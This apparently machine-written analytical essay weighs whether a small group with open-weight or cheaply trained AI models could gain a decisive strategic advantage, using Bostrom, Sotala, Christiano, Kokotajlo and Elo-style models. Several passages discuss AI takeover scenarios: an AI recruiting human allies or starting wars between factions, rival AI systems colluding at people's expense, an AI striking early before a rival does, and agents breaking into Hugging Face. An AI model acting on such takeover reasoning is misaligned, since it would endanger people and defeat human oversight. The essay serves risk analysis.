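At the frontier, compute mattered far more, explaining 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the study's first year, and GPT-4.5, the best of its last. That growth alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

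Private methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the ten main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, and private methods contributed as much to that fall as shared ones. These are the savings a small group needs most, so a leak of methods would help it repeat old capabilities cheaply but wouldn't make it a rival to the leaders.

The evidence is weakest for the developers whose secrets matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside website's estimates. Their result for OpenAI corresponds to an M of about 10, but given the published standard error, the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 550. They also left out reasoning models, which excluded one of the most important private methods of the period. When they added ten of these models, compute explained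 less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

"Secret sauce" also includes using stronger models as teachers. Some of the measured advantage could therefore come from distillation, which a small group could also do without learning any secrets.

### Whether the releases will continue

A small group can stay within about half a year of the frontier only as long as rich companies give their models away. Epoch AI finds that companies often change their minds about this. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights, though it said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

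Companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Axios quotes a software executive who says the use of these models has surged because the flagship models are too expensive. A company that can't sell the best model can still win users by releasing an open one. The incentive is weaker for a company that reaches the frontier, because it would be giving away something customers would pay a high price for.

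Governments could also restrict releases. So far, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders of open models point out that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Critics reply that attackers adapt much faster than organisations such as hospitals can.

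If the releases stopped, the models already public would remain available but fall another year behind the frontier each year. Suppose the last release is half a year behind at the end of 2026. At the cautious rates used earlier, a group that trained its own model with $1 million would start 2.3 years behind and fall another 0.46 years behind each year. The last public release would remain its better choice for about 3.3 years, when both would be 3.8 years behind. A group with $10 million could do better by training its own model after about 1.7 years, when it would be 2.2 years behind.

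## Whether decisive advantage needs a fixed level or a lead

A small group that trains or downloads a model usually gets capabilities the leaders had months or years earlier. How much power those capabilities could give the group depends on what a decisive strategic advantage requires.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". An advantage is always over somebody, even though the word "level" suggests a fixed threshold. Bostrom mostly discusses leads, asking whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future and how wide the gap to the next project might be. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the requirement changes with circumstances. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year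 1000 might not be enough now.

The table applies three readings of the definition to the earlier example, in which a group with $1 million matches today's frontier after 4.2 years while the leaders' spending grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Reading | What a group needs | The group in early 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | capability of at least T | has the advantage if the frontier of 2026 had reached T |
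| Lead | capability greater than every rival's by at least D | doesn't have it, because the leaders have about 90,000 times its effective compute |
| Rising level | capability of at least T(t), which increases as the world's defences improve | has it only if defences improved little in 4.2 years |

Taken literally, the fixed-level reading contradicts itself. Two groups can't both be able to dominate the world against all opposition, because each is part of the other's opposition. So the second group to reach T would end the first one's advantage, unless whoever strikes first wins. But many groups can have the power to destroy at the same time.

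### If a fixed level is enough

Several companies have models at or near the frontier at the end of 2026, and none of them has taken control of the world. Today's frontier is therefore probably below T, unless all of these companies could use their models to do so and have chosen not to.

Suppose instead that T is the frontier of late 2028. At the same rates, the group with $1 million reaches it in late 2034, nearly six years after the leaders. The group's prospects then depend on what the leaders did in between.

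If a leader has already used its decisive advantage, later developers can't gain one. Bostrom calls the likely result a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be anything from a democracy to a single dominant AI. Whoever ran it would want to stop a new rival and would have years of extra progress to help them do so.

The leaders might also hold back. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to gain a decisive advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin rejected it.

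Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use a decisive advantage, including moral objections, the harm to people, dislike of risk, and uncertainty about what would happen afterwards. He expects these reasons to matter less to a superintelligent AI, or to a country that could disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

When the Soviet Union built its own bomb, it gained the power to retaliate but not to rule, because the United States still had its weapons. A small group that reached the level an AI company had when it held back would face the same problem, because the company would still be there with a better model.

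If the leaders used their models to strengthen the world's defences, T would no longer be enough, and the rising-level reading would apply.

The leaders could also lose control of their AI. If it took over, the small group would be its subject or victim. If it did a lot of damage and then failed, the group might need less than T. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes how a catastrophe could cause "global turbulence", in which institutions struggle to coordinate and plan, so that the next uncontrolled AI does even more harm.

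Reaching a fixed level of capability therefore helps a latecomer take control only if every leader held back or failed, and nobody used the intervening years to prepare.

### Chess engines

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. But the same phone would lose to the best chess program running on a powerful computer.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players:

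$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a chess match in which the program Stockfish 5, rated 3290, beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky 3.5 to 0.5. Naroditsky had help from Rybka, an older program rated about 3050.

By the formula, Rybka alone should score about 81% against a champion rated 2800 but only 20% against Stockfish. The first figure is rough because people and programs mostly play in separate rating pools. A 20% score over four games is 0.8 points, so the grandmaster's help made no visible difference, though four games are too few to be strong evidence.

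Rybka played at the same level whether its opponent was a human or another program. Human champions improve very slowly, so a program that passes them by a wide margin stays ahead without further work, but it has to keep improving to hold its place against other programs. If both sides double their playing strength, in the sense that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* uses, the win rate doesn't change.

A takeover attempt could resemble either contest. A chess champion isn't allowed to consult a computer during a game, but a government can use the best AI it can get. Chess players also start with equal pieces, while a small group attempting a takeover would start with a few chips against armies, police forces and enormous data centres. But the group could prepare in secret and choose a target that no AI protects. Better AI helps the defenders only if someone has already deployed it in the right place.

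### Attacks that don't require the best AI

The case for a fixed level is that human bodies and institutions don't improve as fast as AI does. A virus infects a person the same way no matter how capable the best model is, and a parliament takes about as long to pass a law as it did ten years ago.

Sotala argues that an AI without general superintelligence could be dangerous if it had a few "crucial capabilities", such as manipulating people or waging cyber or biological warfare. Sometimes even human intelligence is enough, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. But Sotala also says the skill at biological warfare an AI would need to be dangerous depends on the world's defences, which is closer to the rising-level reading.

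Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers scenarios in which people lose power to many AI systems, none of which dominates the others. The systems' relevant opponents are then humans, so it isn't important whether one system leads the others.

The reading group also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Critics replied that diseases had weakened the empires and that many local people joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could also recruit human allies, or start a war between human factions and advise one of them.

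The Spanish conquests show that a large society can fall before it has time to adapt. But they are weak evidence that a fixed level of capability is enough for decisive advantage, because the Spaniards' weapons were decisive only against people who didn't have them. The same few hundred men could not have conquered France, which had similar weapons.

### Defenders with better AI and more of everything else

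In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario makes the leading AI vastly more powerful while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they were. He argues that if AI could transform the world's industry within a few years, other AI systems could also fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect viruses.

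This is a good objection to a scenario where only the attacker benefits from AI. It is weaker if the attack comes before the filters are in place, or if the defenders can't trust their own AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, the most capable American and Chinese systems make a deal at people's expense.

The objection is stronger for a small group that is years behind. Its opponents would have better models, more copies of them and more time to prepare. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that some dangerous abilities have no natural maximum or depend on an opponent, such as how many targets a model can attack, how fast it works, and how well it adapts to active defenders. In those respects, the small group would be much worse off than the leaders were when they had the same model.

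The reading group discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One member, diegocaleiro, thought this figure was too high, because the team might need to overcome only the armies of the main powers and could steal resources instead of producing them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a team 1,000 times as productive would still have fewer resources than the world's militaries, and that even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. A group with $10 million would have to become another hundred times more productive to reach the same position. He also thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He considered it much more likely that governments would seize a dominant company's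 assets than that the company would get away with stealing everyone else's.

He allowed one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to surprise everyone, because otherwise other investors would have bought into AI research first.

Governments could also intervene directly. Bostrom expects them to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to superintelligence, and says a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. A small secret project is harder to find than a large company but much easier to stop once found.

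### How large a lead is decisive

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the Situational Awareness series on the race to build superintelligence, claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. That claim doesn't establish how far ahead the winner has to be.

Bostrom finds that the follower was one to 60 months behind in six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. He therefore treats a lag of a few months to a few years as normal for strategically important technology. Whether such a lag gives the leader a decisive advantage depends on how much the leader can do before the follower catches up.

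Bostrom gives an example in which an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three months on the rest. A follower six months behind is still three months short of that point when the leader reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this lead would be enough for the leader to disable the other projects.

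On the same timetable, a follower four months behind would be one month short, and a small group two years behind wouldn't have started. If the whole process took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, and none would be far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain a decisive lead even if AI developed gradually in many places. He put the chance of this at at least 30%. He gave countries Elo ratings for war and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the whole world of 1910, which the Elo formula converts to a 91% chance of winning.

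If a 30-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era, and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

The comparison with 1910 overstates Germany's advantage, because a country sent back 30 years would lose its trading partners and its supply of fuel and spare parts. Military strength depends on the surrounding economy, and a small group that bought its chips from others would depend on that economy even more.

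Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. If the world finds 100 ideas a year, a project with 300 private ideas is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the others can find 300 ideas in less than four months. The project would need 3,000 private ideas to stay three years ahead, which is difficult if it gets most of its new ideas from public research.

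Kokotajlo still thinks faster progress also shortens the lead a project needs, but the argument still fails if he is right. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old speed and a three-year lead at ten times that speed both amount to 3,000 ideas, so a project with 300 private ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either speed.

He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely as research is spread more widely. But he thought a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. No small group does close to 30% of that research.

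Kokotajlo also points out that small organisations sometimes gain control of large ones. A company wouldn't have to defeat the American government in a war if it could use AI to make its lobbying and activism effective enough to take the government over. This is the most plausible way around Christiano's arithmetic, though a hidden group would have to reveal itself to try it.

A lead can also grow without any fighting. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson argues that a country could do so if AI made larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. A simple form of such growth is

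$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^2$$

where Y is the size of the economy and a is a constant. Under this equation, an economy twice the size of another grows at twice the percentage rate. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. Trade, shared inventions and physical limits would weaken the effect, so these numbers only illustrate how it works. If growth does take this form, starting small is an even greater disadvantage than it is now.

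### When defences keep improving

Suppose an attack would succeed today if the attacker had a frontier model, and that better defences multiply the effective compute an attacker needs by r each year. The attacker's own effective compute grows by a factor of E a year on a constant budget. It reaches the required level after

$$T = \frac{\ln(F/B)}{\ln E - \ln r}$$

years, where F is the cost of today's frontier run and B is the group's budget, again $500 million and $1 million in the table.

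| Requirement rises each year | Wait if methods improve 3-fold (E = 4.47) | Wait if methods improve 6-fold (E = 8.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 2-fold | 7.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 3-fold | 16 years | 5.7 years |
| 4-fold | 56 years | 7.7 years |
| 5-fold | never | 11 years |

Defences can improve more slowly than the leaders' models and still keep the requirement out of reach. The requirement has to rise more than 4.47-fold a year, while the leaders' effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year at the cautious rate. On a logarithmic scale, a 4.47-fold rise is a little over half of the leaders' progress.

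If defences fully kept pace with the leaders' models, the attacker would need to be as close to the frontier as before, so the rising level would amount to a lead. If defences didn't improve at all, the level would stay fixed. The rising-level reading is therefore the most useful of the three, because people could try to measure how well defences keep pace instead of choosing between definitions.

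A single round of security work only delays the group. If it multiplied the requirement by 100 and no further work followed, the group would need another 3.1 years at the cautious rate.

Nobody has measured r, and it surely differs between kinds of attack. It could be high for software that updates itself every week and close to 1 for diseases. Some defences don't fit the formula. An air filter might stop a virus designed by a much better model just as well as one designed by a weaker model, so more compute would help the attacker only in finding another route. Defences may also improve in steps, because governments can take years to fund and install equipment, and an attacker could succeed during the delay.

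### The power to destroy and the power to rule

Sotala uses the term *major strategic advantage* for enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, such as one that could kill ten million people or more. Several nuclear-armed states already have it, but none can dominate the world. The EA Forum entry says domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it might require safety from existing and future attacks.

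The difference between a large lead and a much larger one shows up when a weak group can try more than once. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes a model of contests that works like a lottery. Each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength, and one draw picks the winner. If strength were proportional to effective compute, an assumption made here only for illustration, a group with 1/500 of the leader's effective compute would win one contest in 501. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one win would be 18%. With 1/90,000 of the leader's effective compute, that chance would be 0.1%.

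Someone who wants to destroy may need only one of those successes, while a ruler has to keep winning. Even a group as strong as its rivals, with a 50% chance in each contest, would have only a 0.1% chance of winning ten in a row. A failed attack warns the defenders, so real attempts aren't independent and 18% is probably too high. But destroying still takes fewer successes than ruling, so a group too far behind to rule could still be dangerous.

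Falling behind might even encourage an early attack. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so a weaker system might act immediately despite poor odds because its odds would be worse later. People could reason the same way. A small group that wanted to dominate, and whose lag grows by almost half a year every year, would gain little by waiting, and its failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

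A successful group would also have to stay united. Bostrom describes 100 conspirators, of whom 60 could seize power and exclude the other 40. But 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could do the same again. Each conspirator therefore has a reason to fear the first exclusion, as would each of a few dozen people in a secret project. An AI that acted as a single agent wouldn't have this problem, which is one reason Bostrom thinks the AI, rather than its builders, might end up in charge.
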